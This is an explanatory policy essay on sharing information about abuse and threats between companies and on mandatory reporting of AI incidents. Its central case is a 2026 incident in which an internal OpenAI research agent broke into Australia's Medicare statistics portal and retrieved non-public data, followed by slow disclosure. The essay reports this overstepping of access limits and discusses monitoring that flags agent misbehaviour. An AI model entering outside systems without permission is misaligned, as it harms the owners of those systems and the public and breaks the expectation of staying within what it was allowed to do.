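The Tech Coalition has credited Lantern with helping companies act against roughly 100,000 accounts in 2024. Some of these accounts might have been found without Lantern, and the total doesn't show how many the companies acted against by mistake.

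A mistake can do more harm when companies share signals than when it stays within one company. Google closed the account of the father in San Francisco who had photographed his son for a doctor, and kept it closed after the police cleared him. Had Google also shared his e-mail address as a signal, other companies might have investigated him with even less context than Google had. If two of them had then banned him, three companies would have seemed to reach the same conclusion independently, though all three decisions rested on one misread photo. Companies that share signals therefore need a way to withdraw them, but a company that keeps an account closed after the police clear its owner is unlikely to tell other companies that he was cleared.

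AI companies have an interest in the same work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new tool for detecting CSAM alongside *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which linked to Lantern to support its point that catching offenders takes many organisations.

For other dangers, the nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their safeguards, and worrying abilities of their models. This information is mostly about methods and models, so sharing it is less likely to shut out an innocent person. Speed matters more, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's until both fix it.

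CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the government involved. It recommends including people from AI companies in a proposed centre for sharing information about AI threats, holding regular joint exercises, and conducting a review after each incident.

None of this is designed for sharing the names of people whom a company has banned for talking about violence, and copying Lantern for that purpose would be risky. A company that receives the fingerprint of an abuse image can look for the file on its own service and have a reviewer confirm it. A company told that someone "discussed an attack" elsewhere would have to either trust the other company's judgement or see the conversation itself, which is what users would least want shared.

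### The Medicare portal

AI companies also have to decide whom to tell when their own model causes the harm. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

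Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November show how long it took to pass on the news. The dates in this table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
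| From then until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Each delay had a different cause. The first was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the breach.

The second delay is the one a deadline could have shortened, since OpenAI's security team already knew.

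OpenAI was partly responsible for the third too. It sent its warning at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government caused the rest of the delay. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that official procedures were built for malicious attacks. Staff weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

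The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. But for 83 days the agency didn't know that the agent had found a weakness in its portal, and OpenAI knew for at least 29 of those days. Someone else could have used the same weakness in the meantime, and the agency had no reason to check.

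The delay also damaged trust in OpenAI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

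### Legal duties to report AI incidents

California and the European Union had both passed reporting rules before the breach. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers of the largest models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

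The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

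OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia, longer than any of these limits, but that doesn't necessarily mean it broke either law. California's definition mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, or in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nothing of that kind has been disclosed about the Medicare breach. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, but someone would have to decide whether this breach was serious. Under both sets of rules, companies report to a regulator in California or Europe, not to the Australian agency that needed to repair its website.

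PM&C called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, covering "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. In November the government announced it would make reporting compulsory and create a regulator (The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026) and aims to introduce legislation in 2027.

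*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that governments should collect reports and also be able to take countermeasures against the threats they learn about. Taking countermeasures depends on receiving few enough reports to act on them.

Australia's definition will therefore matter as much as its deadline. In OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks, software flagged about one task in 1,200 for fairly serious misbehaviour. At that rate, a company that ran ten million such tasks a day would get about 8,300 flags a day, and a regulator that received them all would soon have more reports than it could handle, as the CyberTipline does. A duty to warn the owner of any outside system that a model enters without permission would be much narrower. It would have covered the Medicare breach, and a reviewer could usually tell whether it applied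 without judging the model's intentions.
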